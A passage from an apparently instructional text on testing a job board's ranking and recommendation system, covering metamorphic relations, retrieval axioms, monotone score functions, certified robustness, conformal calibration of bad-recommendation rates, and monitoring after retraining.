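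Another test checked whether a search for a word, restricted to text files, listed the same files in the same order as the text files in the unrestricted results. On average, Google's two lists of up to 20 text files had 41% of their files in common, and Yahoo!'s had 75%. For "tumefied", Google's lists shared one file out of 20. Zhou and colleagues argue that when two such lists differ, users will prefer one of them, so the designers should improve whatever produced the other. Their argument is a sensible reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that either list is bad, since two quite different lists can be equally useful.

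Xiang later tested Google, Bing, the Chinese version of Bing, and Baidu with seven relations and more than 50 million queries over nine months. Zhou, Xiang and Chen (2016), in *Metamorphic testing for software quality assessment*, also report studies of these four engines. The table gives some of the average violation rates from Xiang's thesis:

| Violation | Google | Bing | Chinese Bing | Baidu |
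|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result disappears when the search is limited to its own domain, such as .com (English) | 2.6% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 15.4% |
| The same, for Chinese queries | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| A result disappears when its title is added to the query (English) | 9.5% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| The same, for Chinese queries | 14.2% | 10.5% | 18.4% | 2.3% |
| The top result falls out of the first 50 when the search is limited to its domain | 0.7% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

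No engine is best in every case. Google has the lowest rate for English queries in the first test and Bing has the lowest in the second, while Baidu's rates are far lower for Chinese queries than for English ones. A team that tested only one relation could easily misjudge which engine was more reliable.

Xiang calls a violation of the first rule a failure because, according to the engines' manuals, a domain restriction keeps matching results. A violation of the title rule is only an *anomaly*, an unexpected result that developers should look into. The job board should make the same distinction. If a relation follows from a written requirement, a violation counts as a failure of the ranker. If the relation is only somebody's expectation, a person has to judge the violation first.

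### Adapting relations to a first page

Many relations hold for a complete set of results but not for the first ten. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (Tu and Lee, 2025) gives the example that a search for all universities in Asia should return every result of a search for all universities in Taiwan. However, the first ten results for Asia could correctly include no Taiwanese universities.

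For filters, testers can use a rule about positions instead. If a job is at position $i$ and the filter removes $n$ of the jobs above it, that job should move to position $i-n$. Suppose a search for "nurse" shows a part-time job in sixth place, and three of the five jobs above it are full-time. When the visitor ticks "part-time", the job should move up to third.

If it only reaches fifth place, two other part-time jobs have moved ahead of it. This may be because the retrieval stage passes on only 500 candidates. If the board filters before retrieval, part-time jobs outside the original 500 can now get in, and some may deserve to rank above the jobs already there. The filtered page would then be right, and the violation would mean that the original search had missed good jobs.

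### R4 when the ranker is partly random

To test R4, the engineers take a sample of profiles, change the first name in each, and request recommendations for both versions from the same frozen copy of the model and the listings. If the ranker is deterministic, any difference between the two recommendation lists violates R4.

But the board might reserve a place on the page for a randomly chosen new listing, to find out whether anyone likes it. An approximate retrieval method might also return slightly different candidates when the servers are busy. The engineers should first try to remove such randomness from the test, for example by giving both requests the same *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They have to derive the seed from something other than the name. If the program computes it from the whole profile, changing Maria to Martin will change the random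 choices even though the model doesn't use names.

If some randomness remains, the engineers need to know how much the list changes when the profile stays the same. Xiang's thesis has a test much like R4, in which swapping the words of a query such as "Seoul traffic" should leave the results mostly the same. On average, Google's two lists shared about 48 of their first 50 results, and the other three engines' lists shared about 34 or 35. On one day in January 2014, "Seoul traffic" returned 25 results on Bing and "traffic Seoul" returned none. Six weeks later, each query returned about three million results, and the two lists shared 36 of their first 50.

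Live systems also change from hour to hour. Zhou and colleagues repeated the same 100 tests every hour for four weeks, comparing results with and without a file-type restriction. The average overlap between the two sets of results varied between 70% and 76% for Google. For Live Search, it was usually around 80% but fell to 69% one day. If the job board's engineers requested Maria's list in the morning and Martin's at midnight, they could mistake such a change for an effect of the name.

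They can separate the two by making two requests with the original name and one with the new name for each profile, close together and in random order. Suppose the two lists for the original name share 9.4 of their ten jobs on average, while lists for different names share 9.1. The name then accounts for 0.3 of a job per list.

The owners still have to decide how much is too much. They might rewrite R4 to say that changing the name replaces, on average, at most 0.1 more jobs per page than repeating the request does, and require 95% confidence, as they do for R2. If the difference between the two comparisons varies from profile to profile with a standard deviation of one job, a ranker that ignores names will pass 80% of the time when the sample has

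$$n \geq \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times 1}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 619$$

profiles. That is 1,857 requests, which a program can make without any labelling.

This average can hide a serious fault, as averages did for R2. If changing the name replaces four jobs for 2% of applicants and none for the rest, the average is 0.08 and the ranker may pass. The engineers should look at the profiles with the largest differences and repeat those requests many times. They should also compare results by group of names and set a limit for each group.

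Overlap also doesn't measure order. Zhou and colleagues measure that separately, by counting how many places each shared result moves. If one list reads a, b, c and the other c, a, b, the results move by one, one and two places, an average of 1.33, even though the overlap is complete. Neither measure shows whether the changes favour anyone. Random swaps should give the better-paid job sometimes to Martin and sometimes to Maria. If Martin gets it nearly every time, the owners have a problem even if the lists differ very little.

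### Retrieval axioms

Some rules compare two listings for one query instead of two queries. Researchers in information retrieval call them *retrieval axioms*. The best known says that more occurrences of a query term should not lower a document's score. For a one-word query $q$ and two documents of equal length,

$$c(q,d_1) > c(q,d_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s(q,d_1) \geq s(q,d_2)$$

where $c$ counts how often the word occurs in a document and $s$ is the ranker's score.

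Older rankers computed their scores from word counts with a formula, so people could check on paper whether a ranker satisfied an axiom such as "replacing an unimportant word in a listing with a query word should not lower the listing's score". For a neural ranker, engineers have to test examples. They could replace one unimportant word in a listing with "nurse" and see whether the listing's score for the query "nurse" goes down. Repeating this with 1,000 listings gives the share of cases in which the axiom holds. A ranker that assigned scores at random would pass about half the time, so a pass rate of 60% would be poor.

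A good ranker can break the axiom too. Suppose a listing for a hospital cleaner uses the word "nurse" four times, because it mentions the nurses' station, changing room and canteen and gives the head nurse as the contact. A listing of the same length for a night nurse uses the word twice. The axiom puts the cleaning job first, but a ranker that has learned what the listings are about will correctly put the nursing job first. It may also have learned that fraudsters repeat popular words to attract clicks, and therefore give a lower score to a listing that says "nurse" twenty times.

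The axiom is meant for documents that are otherwise equal, which real listings rarely are. Edited listings come closer, but swapping in a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and that may change a neural ranker's scores. A program that only counts words would always satisfy the axiom and still rank the cleaner above the nurse. The job board should therefore use axioms to find where a ranker behaves oddly, and leave them out of its acceptance thresholds unless a requirement depends on them.

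### Where the relations come from

People who know the domain can usually think of only a few relations. To help them find more, Tu and Lee provide seven general patterns, such as "an added condition returns a subset" and "the same items come back whatever the sort order". Their program runs a set of queries and looks for these patterns in the results. A person then decides whether there is a logical reason for each match. On a university's course search, for example, a lecturer's name returned the same courses in Latin letters as in Chinese characters, which suggests a rule to test on every other lecturer.

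The method is useful when nobody has a specification, but the relations it proposes come from the behaviour of the system under test. If the job board always left out jobs with no stated salary, a tester might mistake that pattern for a rule and then use it to judge the faulty behaviour correct. Someone has to justify each relation without relying on the results it was drawn from.

Language models can suggest relations too. Zheng and colleagues, who surveyed 93 studies on language models and metamorphic testing, describe systems that derive relations from requirements, documentation and source code, and others that write the test programs. For a search system, the most important error rate is the share of proposed relations that a correct system would break. The job board can estimate this rate by asking a recruiter to look for a counterexample to each proposal before anyone runs it. For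 example, a recruiter could reject the plausible relation "A search for a more senior job should return better-paid vacancies" because a charity director may earn less than a junior banker.

This review is important because the tests are so easy to run. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three language models, using only 36 relations. At that scale, a single wrong relation can produce most of the alarms. Suppose the job board has ten relations and tests each on 1,000 pairs of searches. The ranker violates each of the nine sound relations in 1% of pairs, which gives 90 violations in total, and violates the one wrong relation in 30%, which gives 300. More than three-quarters of the violations are then false alarms, and engineers may soon stop reading the list.

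### When a ranker breaks a rule

A violation means that the ranker, the rule or the test is at fault. People also write bad rules without using a language model. Racharak and colleagues have a rule that adding a negation should reverse a model's answer. In their example, "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means much the same as "common", so a correct model should give the same answer and break the rule. Xiang's word-swap test has a similar weakness, because changing the order of words can change what a query means. Its word lists include "London" and "book", and while "London book" sounds like a request for something to read, "book London" could come from someone planning a trip.

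The engineers can deal with a violation in the following order:

1. Repeat both requests, to see whether the violation was a chance event.
2. Read the changed input and ask whether a job seeker would want the relation to hold for it.
3. Find the requirement or specification from which the relation follows.
4. Trace the fault through retrieval, scoring, re-ranking and filters.

If the second step shows that the relation is wrong, the engineers should correct or withdraw it. They will also be tempted to change or withdraw sound relations that their new ranker breaks, so somebody outside the team should approve each change. The engineers should also rerun the corrected test on the old ranker, so that the same test applies to both.

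When nearly every ranker breaks a rule, the rule deserves suspicion before the rankers do. Zhou and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a rule that was rarely broken, which was that adding a word to a query should not bring in more pages. An engine might legitimately break this rule if it counted only pages above some relevance score, but violations would then be common. Because they were rare, a fault was the more likely explanation.

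A ranker can also pass because its engineers have tuned it to the tests. EvalRS asks teams to optimise for the leaderboard in its second phase, which is reasonable in a contest but would make an acceptance test unreliable. A fixed set of paired wordings has the same weakness as a reused sample for R2, since an engineer could add the pairs to a table of synonyms. Metamorphic relations make this easy to guard against. Because nobody has to label the inputs, testers can draw new searches from the log for every run and keep a fixed set only for comparing versions.

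New searches don't help if engineers exploit the rule itself. A recommender that gave everyone the same ten jobs would satisfy R4 perfectly. The testers should therefore pair each rule that forbids a change with one that demands a change. When they replace Maria's name, the list must stay the same, and when they replace "nurse" with "welder" as her occupation, most of the list must change. (For some rules, engineers can instead build the model so that it cannot break them.)

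Even with honest, well-designed tests, the owners don't know how many more they need. In *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can list all the properties a program must have, so nobody can state what share of them a set of relations covers. Their more modest standard is to check each source input with at least $k$ relations, each requiring something different of the outputs. In experiments on seven programs, test suites that scored higher on their measure usually found more faults. With $k=2$, the job board might check each sampled search with a change of wording, which should not change the results, and with the part-time filter, which should move jobs up.

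That standard spreads the tests more evenly, but it can't reveal kinds of fault nobody has thought of. The owners can get a rough idea of what their tests miss by replaying old faults. If the complaints inbox and the engineers' records contain 40 reproducible faults and the tests detect 14, the other 26 show where to write new tests. The owners can also plant faults, for example by switching off the filter for closed listings on a test copy, and see whether anything raises an alarm. The share of faults the tests detect applies only to faults that someone has already met or imagined, and visitors who leave without complaining add nothing to the inbox.

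## Building in or calibrating a guarantee

A ranker that has passed every test can still break a rule on the next search. For some requirements, the job board's owners can do better than testing by enforcing the rule outside the model, building it into the model's arithmetic, or proving that a trained model obeys it. If none of this is possible, they can adjust the ranker's output until the share of bad recommendations stays below a limit with known confidence. The guarantees that need the fewest assumptions cover the least of what visitors care about, and only adjusting the output addresses whether a job suits the person who sees it.

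### A filter outside the model

R1 requires that the board never show an expired posting. Once the ranker has scored its candidates, a few lines of ordinary code can drop every posting that its employer has closed or whose closing date has passed. The board builds the page from the rest, so the page contains no expired posting, whatever the scores. Because this argument doesn't depend on how the ranker works, the engineers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the argument.

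The argument depends on the software around the ranker. Every posting has to pass through the filter before it reaches the visitor, including postings in email alerts, paid placements and the "similar jobs" box that another team added last year. The expiry data also have to be unambiguous. If a posting closes on 31 October, the time zone in which that day ends has to be specified, and the code needs a rule for postings where the employer left the date blank.

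Caches are the most likely reason for a closed posting to stay on the site. Suppose the filter caches each posting's status for up to 5 minutes, and the web server caches finished pages for up to 10. A posting that its employer closes at noon can then stay on the site until 12:15. Scheduled closing dates are easier to handle, because the server can discard a cached page as soon as the earliest closing date on it passes. For early closures, the board needs to either clear the caches or check the ten postings it is about to show against the main database. If the database doesn't respond, the code has to hide the postings, or R1 may fail during every outage.

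Testers can check all this with ordinary methods, such as simulating the clock, sending a closed posting through every route, and reviewing the code for pages built without the filter. They don't need assessors or a sample of searches. However, these checks show only that the system meets its specification. The filter will still let through a job that an employer has filled without closing the posting.

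Filtering out expired candidates does little harm to ranking quality if it happens before the board picks the top ten. If a tenth of the 500 candidates have expired, 450 remain to fill the page. Filtering after the top ten are picked would leave an average of one gap per page.

### Rules inside the score

A filter can't enforce a rule about scores, for example that if two postings differ only in distance, the nearer one never scores lower. Engineers can test this as a metamorphic relation, or they can use a *monotone* score function, which cannot break it. If $x$ and $x'$ describe two postings that differ only in feature $j$, a score $s$ that is monotone in that feature satisfies

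$$x'_j \geq x_j \;\Rightarrow\; s(x') \geq s(x)$$

One way to build such a function is to let training choose the size of each step but not its direction. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) does this for curves that convert a model's confidence in a relevance decision into an estimate of the decision's reliability. Each curve has values $a_1, \dots, a_J$ at fixed points, with

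$$a_j = b + \sum_{r<j} \ln(1+e^{\eta_r})$$

Training can set $b$ and every $\eta_r$ to any number. Since $\ln(1+e^{\eta})$ is always positive, each value is higher than the one before.

The job board could use such a curve for nearness, with points at 40, 20, 10 and 0 km. If training gives $b=-1$ and $\eta = 0, -2, 1$, the steps are 0.69, 0.13 and 1.31. Distance then adds −1.00 to the score at 40 km, −0.31 at 20 km, −0.18 at 10 km and 1.13 at 0 km. Different training data would change the steps but could never rank the job 40 km away above the one 20 km away.

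Features that affect one another are harder to handle. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) describes a ranker that stores values at the corners of a grid and learns them from pairs of better and worse items. Training never lets a value fall from one corner to the next in a constrained direction. A grid over $D$ features has at least $2^D$ corners, which is over a million for 20 features. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) avoids such a large grid by adding a penalty during training whenever the score moves the wrong way. The paper cites a comparison in which such penalties worked better than hard constraints. But a penalty only discourages violations, so engineers would still have to test for them.

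Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, guaranteed monotonicity without restricting the network's design. Their method searches for counterexamples and enforces monotonicity when the model makes a prediction. It works for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Also using the counterexamples in training sometimes made the models more accurate. Giunchiglia and colleagues mention similar gains from building logical rules into models.

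A hotel ranker in commercial use gives a better idea of the cost. Quan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MERIT*, wanted hotels on the Chinese travel site Fliggy to get a clear reward for improving their service. The predicted click rate in their model is the sum of two networks,

$$\text{pCTR} = \phi(E, q) + \psi(E)$$

where $q$ holds indicators of the hotel's quality and $E$ describes the customer, the search and the hotel. They allow only positive weights in $\phi$, so raising an indicator cannot lower its output. The model predicts bookings in the same way, and the ranking score is the product of the two predictions.

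Quan and colleagues' monotone network was about as accurate as an ordinary network. After training on 300 million examples, it had a 0.8969 chance of scoring a booked hotel above an unbooked one, compared with 0.8966 for the ordinary network. Adding a training objective that favours good hotels lowered this to 0.8943, which was within the 0.005 loss they had decided to accept. In a two-week live experiment against the ordinary network, the version they later deployed raised the booking rate by 1.50% and the average quality score of the hotels displayed by 3.02%.

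However, the guarantee covers only what reaches the score through $q$. Room inventory is one of the quality indicators, but the data also list it among the ordinary hotel features. If the unconstrained network $\psi$ also takes it as input, adding rooms could still lower the part of a hotel's score that comes from $\psi$.

A built-in rule also has to be right in every case, because the model can't learn exceptions to it. If the job board made its score monotone in pay, a posting offering a care assistant £400,000 a year would have to score at least as high as the same posting at £25,000. An unconstrained ranker could have learned to score such postings lower, since they are usually fraudulent.

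### Proofs about a trained ranker

Engineers can also try to prove a guarantee about a ranker after training it. One such guarantee, for rankers that read text, is *certified top-K robustness*. According to *RobustMask* (2025), a ranker has this property for a query if no document below position $K$ can reach the top $K$ when an attacker replaces words in that document, within stated limits. The job board might want this with $K=10$, to stop employers from reaching the first page by rewording their listings.

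A 200-word posting with four synonyms for each word can be reworded in about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways by replacing ten words, which is too many to check one by one. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) instead certifies a *smoothed* ranker, which scores a document by averaging over randomly altered copies. A theorem limits how far substitutions can raise that average, provided that every word has as many permitted substitutes as each of its synonyms. A program then checks whether this limit is low enough to keep the document out of the top $K$. *RobustMask* hides random words instead of replacing them.

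A simplified version shows how averaging scores over copies of a posting with hidden words limits the effect of an edit. Suppose the ranker gives scores between 0 and 1, and each copy of a 200-word posting shows only 20 random words. If an employer changes two words, 81% of the copies show neither of them and keep the same score. The average can therefore rise by at most 0.19, and a posting that trails the tenth result by more than that will stay off the first page.

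The drawback is that the ranker has to work from a tenth of the text. If each copy showed 100 words, the ranker would probably order the postings better, but only 25% of the copies would be unaffected and the limit would rise to 0.75, which is nearly useless. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed ranker, so the board would have to use that version on the live site.

A program can in principle settle such questions exactly for a small ReLU network by working through the combinations of on and off units. A network with 24 units has up to about 17 million combinations, and one with 100 has up to about $10^{30}$. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but exact proofs become impractical long before a network is large enough to process text well. Anyone who offers the board a proof should state the size of the model, how much change the proof allows, and the share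 of real queries for which the check succeeds, because the rest still need testing.

Other work concerns changes to an item's features, such as its price or rating. *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026) measures how close items are under the ranking function in use, even if the function's scores are hidden. An earlier analysis gave a formula for the change needed to alter a ranking, but only under strong assumptions about the function and the data. The 2026 paper uses a probabilistic definition instead, so its results are weaker than a proof that no small change can alter the ranking.

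None of these results shows that the top ten items belong there. A ranker could have a perfect certificate and still always put the hospital cleaner above the night nurse. The word "proof" also has a weaker meaning in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which explains that its "preference proofs" are structures that someone can check, not formal derivations. A language model writes these proofs, such as the claim that a customer likes comfortable headphones, with a link to the review that supports it. The researchers check whether removing the review weakens the claim and whether removing the claim affects the recommendation.

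### Calibrating the share of bad recommendations

Judging whether a job is suitable takes judgment, so neither a filter nor a proof can keep unsuitable jobs out of the recommendations, but the owners can still limit how common they are. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works with any trained ranker. It returns lists of varying length and keeps the expected share of bad items, called the *false discovery rate*, below a chosen limit. Unlike the sampling test for R2, which accepts or rejects a finished ranker, this method shortens the ranker's lists to meet the limit.

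For the job board, the steps would be as follows:

1. Define a bad recommendation, for example as an unsuitable job.
2. Set aside a random sample of users whose data played no part in training, and have assessors label the jobs that the ranker might recommend to them.
3. Give each job a score from 0 to 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the ranker's average estimate of the probability that the item is better than another candidate.
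4. Start with a strict threshold, such as 0.99, and recommend only jobs that reach it. For each user, calculate the share of these jobs that are bad, counting an empty list as zero.
5. Average the shares over all the users and add a safety margin. If the total is below the limit, lower the threshold by 0.01 and repeat steps 4 and 5.
6. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the one before it.

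The safety margin can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below the true mean. If $b_i$ is the bad share for user $i$, $\alpha$ the limit and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error, a threshold passes when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} < \alpha$$

Say the owners have 2,000 calibration users and want a limit of 10% with 90% confidence, so $\delta$ is 0.1. The margin is $\sqrt{2.303/4000}$, or 2.4 percentage points, and the observed share must be at most 7.6%. With invented results, part of the search might look like this:

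| Threshold | Observed bad share | With margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.8% | 4.2% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 4.1% | 6.5% | Pass |
| 0.70 | 7.2% | 9.6% | Pass |
| 0.69 | 7.5% | 9.9% | Pass |
| 0.68 | 7.9% | 10.3% | Stop |

The board would use 0.69. Testing several thresholds doesn't reduce the confidence level, unlike the engineers' repeated resubmission of a failed ranker, because the order of the thresholds is fixed in advance and the search stops at the first failure. The search can select a threshold that breaks the limit only if the earliest such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

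Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it is conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any other valid bound in its place. With 500 users, the observed share would have to be at most 5.2%, and with 8,000 it could be as high as 8.8%. With fewer than 116 users, no threshold could pass, even if assessors found no bad recommendations.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on two collections of search queries, using a 90% confidence level for both. For the Yahoo collection, they used 8,000 queries for calibration and set a limit of 30% on the bad share. For the Microsoft Bing collection, they used 1,500 queries and a limit of 50%. They randomly divided the held-out queries into calibration and test sets 100 times. The bad share stayed within the limit as often as the confidence level required, and was usually close to the limit.

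These are loose limits, since few job seekers would be happy if half their recommendations were bad. The experiments also defined a good item by its rank among the candidates, for example as one in the top fifth. By that definition, a fifth of the candidates count as good even when all of them are useless, so the board should keep its own definition of "suitable".

The method can also serve other aims, such as diversity, as long as engineers calibrate it on the lists that users will see. In another experiment on the Yahoo data, Angelopoulos and colleagues cut each long list to its three most varied items before measuring the share of bad items. Average diversity rose by 15%, and the share of bad items stayed within the 30% limit.

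The main drawback is shorter lists. A nurse in a small town may get two recommendations or none. Because an empty list counts as zero, a recommender can meet every limit by showing nothing. The owners therefore need a second requirement, for instance that at least 90% of users receive five or more recommendations. If no threshold satisfies both requirements, they need a better ranker.

### Conformal methods and stability

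The method belongs to a family that grew out of *conformal prediction*, in which statisticians use held-out cases to turn a model's outputs into sets or ranges that contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, apply a relative of it to videos that users flag as unwanted. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average flagged share among $n$ calibration users at threshold $\lambda$, they choose the lowest threshold for which

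$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

With 2,000 users and a limit of 10%, this allows an observed share of about 9.95%, compared with 7.6% under Hoeffding's bound. But the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the calibration samples the owners might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give them a threshold that breaks the limit.

De Toni and colleagues used data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Removing risky videos kept the flagged share within the limit, but nDCG fell sharply because the lists became shorter. Replacing the risky videos with ones the user had already seen and not flagged preserved more of the nDCG. However, this pushed the flagged share over the limit, because people sometimes flagged a video only on the second viewing, often after skipping it the first time. The share stayed within the limit when the replacements included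 only videos the user had watched for a while. The job board would face a similar problem if it filled gaps with postings the applicant had already seen, because she may have ignored them as unsuitable.

Other conformal methods give a range of positions for each item. *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of items whose true order is known and adds new ones whose order is not. The known items' final positions depend on where the new ones fall, so nobody can directly measure the ranker's error on them. An earlier method assumed the worst case, while this one calculates how likely each final position is. For example, if a job is in the middle of nine known jobs and ten new ones arrive, there is a 74% probability that between three and seven of the new ones will rank below it. This calculation requires the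 known and new items to be *exchangeable*, meaning that no item was more likely than any other to be among the known ones.

The calculation made the ranges up to 36% shorter. In one test on chemical compounds with a 90% target, the average relative length fell from 72.50% to 57.64%. That is still about 58 places in a list of 100, so the job board could seldom use such a range to decide whether a posting belongs on the first page. The range does accurately reflect how uncertain the ranker's exact positions are.

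Stability results instead address the risk that the list may depend on accidents in the training data. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) considers the removal of a single training example. Two items with nearly equal scores can change places even if the scores barely move. The paper's method adds to the top $k$ any items that are almost tied with the last one, so that the lists before and after the removal usually share at least $k$ items. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data, but it requires that removing one example rarely changes the scores by much. Engineers can meet this requirement by averaging models trained on random subsets of the data.

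Liang and colleagues tried this on Netflix film ratings, taking 100 random samples of 1,000 users and listing the 20 films with the best average ratings in each. In the worst sample, removing one user changed the ordinary top 20 in 85.3% of cases. With their method, the lists with and without that user shared fewer than 20 films in at most 3.8% of cases, and the average list had 21.22 films. One or two extra items are a minor drawback, but the result covers the loss of only one user's data, and a retrained job recommender will have thousands of new examples. The result also doesn't show whether the 20 films are any good.

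Some methods consider the worst case without giving a guarantee of this kind. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the list with the highest expected rating under the least favourable distribution near its estimates. On three sets of ratings, the method produced more varied lists at the same accuracy. It makes the lists less sensitive to errors in the estimates but does not limit the share of bad recommendations.

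### What can break a calibrated limit

The job board's calibrated limit of 10% is an average over users, so, like R2, it can be met while one group is badly served. If a tenth of users have just signed up and 45% of their recommendations are bad, against 6% for everyone else, the overall share is 9.9% and the limit holds. The Kuaishou data showed a milder form of this problem. All users shared one threshold, and those who flagged many videos influenced it most, so the system probably removed more than it needed to for the rest. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each group, or for each user with enough data. For the 20 occupational groups in R3, that would take 10,000 labelled users at 500 per group, and the observed share in each group would have to be at most 5.2%.

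The guarantee also depends on future users resembling the calibration users. If an advertising campaign raises the share of newcomers from 10% to 25%, the overall bad share rises to 15.75%, even though the ranker and the threshold haven't changed. A retrained ranker may give different scores to the same jobs, so the guarantee no longer covers the old threshold. The recommendations can also change what people do next, which changes the data. De Toni and colleagues had this problem in their own experiment, where the calibration cases didn't include videos that people were seeing for a second time.

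Label errors distort this limit as they do R2's. If assessors overlook a quarter of the bad recommendations, the owners could calibrate to 7.5% instead of 10%, which lowers the highest acceptable observed share to 5.1%. To do so, they would first have to estimate how much the assessors overlook. Flags from users cost less than assessors' labels but miss far more. Even among the Kuaishou users who flagged anything during the month, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand, and many people probably skip what they dislike without flagging it. If job seekers flag one unwanted job in five, a 2% limit on flagged jobs allows 10% of recommended jobs to be unwanted. Adding calibration users would not help, because Hoeffding's margin covers only chance, and these errors all lower the observed share.

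## Checking the system in service, after retraining and by outside audit

Suppose the job board's ranker meets all its requirements in March. By June, most of the postings from the tests have closed, school leavers have started searching, and the engineers have retrained the model many times. (Some companies retrain a large model in full only occasionally and update its weights daily in between, as Iqbal and colleagues describe.) The March results are about an earlier model, earlier postings and earlier visitors, so the owners have to keep testing as long as the board is running.

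### Why a pass expires

Employers and visitors change what the ranker has to handle. A new qualification may start to appear in nursing postings, or a factory may close and hundreds of people search for the same trade in one week. A change in the mix of queries alone can make the ranker fail a requirement. If descriptions such as "work with animals" grew from 10% to 30% of searches, the average for the ranker that scored 92.8% overall but did badly on descriptions would fall to about 82%.

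The ranker itself also causes changes. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes recommendation as a loop in which the system collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the model's recommendations influence what users do next. People's interests can shift towards what the recommender has already shown them, which *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) calls "self-induced concept drift". *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) compares two toy film recommenders. The first learns from ratings of films it chose and wrongly infers that two users have the same taste. The second recommends films at random and does not make this mistake.

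The loop can also distort the tests. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a system's decisions can alter its later validation data as well as its training data. Suppose the engineers test a new ranker on last month's applications, and it ranks a good welding job first that the old ranker never showed. Nobody had the chance to apply for that job, so the test counts it as a mistake. R2 mostly avoids this problem because assessors judge the postings themselves, as long as their pool includes results from methods other than the live ranker.

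Researchers disagree about how the feedback loop affects users over time. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that users' behaviour became more alike with each cycle, and that some users lost more from this than others. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), only some recommenders made users more alike, but most concentrated purchases on fewer items. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated regular retraining on retail and music data. As more people followed the recommendations, individual users sometimes consumed a wider variety of items, while overall demand often became more concentrated on popular ones.

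Both can happen at once. Suppose ten job seekers each apply to two different local employers, 20 in all. If the recommender persuades them all to apply to the same five large firms instead, each person applies to more employers, but only five employers receive applications. The simulations depend on assumptions about how people respond to recommendations, so they can't predict how large this effect would be on a job board. But concentration probably does more harm there than on a music site, because a vacancy usually goes to one applicant, while any number of people can play the same song. The owners should therefore track the share of applications that goes to the most popular 1% of postings.

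The board can weaken the feedback loop by collecting some data that the ranker did not shape. Iqbal and colleagues describe FairPairs, a method that randomises the order of neighbouring results so that clicks on them don't simply reflect position. *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that there is a feedback loop to the extent that a recommender learns from reactions to its own output. The board could measure that extent by recording whether a visitor reached a posting through search, recommendations, an email or the front page.

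### What to test, and when

The owners cannot repeat every test after every retraining, because assessors would have to label hundreds of searches each time. They can run the automatic tests on each new model and have assessors label only a monthly sample of searches.

| When | What runs | If something fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before each retrained model goes live | R1 on every route to the page; R4 on new pairs of profiles; metamorphic relations on new searches; recent labelled searches, by occupational group | The engineers keep the current model |
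| Every day | A scan of the logs for expired postings; counts of complaints, empty result pages and each kind of query | An engineer looks for the cause that day |
| Every month | Fresh samples for R2 and R3; calls to employers to ask whether their listed jobs are still open | The owners follow the rules below |
| After any other change, such as a new page layout | The tests linked to the changed part | The engineers withdraw the change |

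Iqbal and colleagues recommend separate metrics for each layer of the system and dashboards that track shifts in the data. The job board's engineers could measure how often the retrieval stage finds postings that assessors have labelled suitable. If that figure drops after retraining, they know to examine the retrieval stage before any visitor is affected.

A monthly sample can miss a bad day. Suppose the engineers release a new model every night, and on one day of a 30-day month half of all searches fail, while 2% fail on the other days. The failure rate for the month is

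$$\frac{29 \times 2\% + 50\%}{30} = 3.6\%$$

which meets R2. The checks before release therefore have to catch sudden failures. One cheap check is to run the old and new models on the same thousand searches and count how many of the first ten results differ. If retraining usually replaces one result per page and tonight's model replaces six, someone should read a sample of the pages before the model goes live.

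The monthly test will also raise false alarms. With 336 searches and ten failures allowed, a ranker that really fails 2% of searches passes 92% of the time. Over 12 months, it has a 63% chance of missing the mark at least once. The owners shouldn't withdraw a good model for that, so they can agree on three outcomes in advance:

- With ten failures or fewer, the ranker has met R2 for the month.
- With 11 to 24, the sample doesn't settle the matter. The assessors label a second, larger sample, whose size and pass mark the owners have already fixed.
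- With 25 or more, the sample shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is over 5%, and the engineers prepare a rollback.

A *rollback* returns the previous model to service. It helps only if the new model caused the failure. If a factory closure has brought many unfamiliar searches to the board, the previous model will probably do no better, and it may do worse because its training data are older. Before rolling back, the engineers should therefore test the previous model on the failed searches. They also have to keep everything that belongs to that model, including its embeddings and any calibrated threshold, and practise switching back before they need to.

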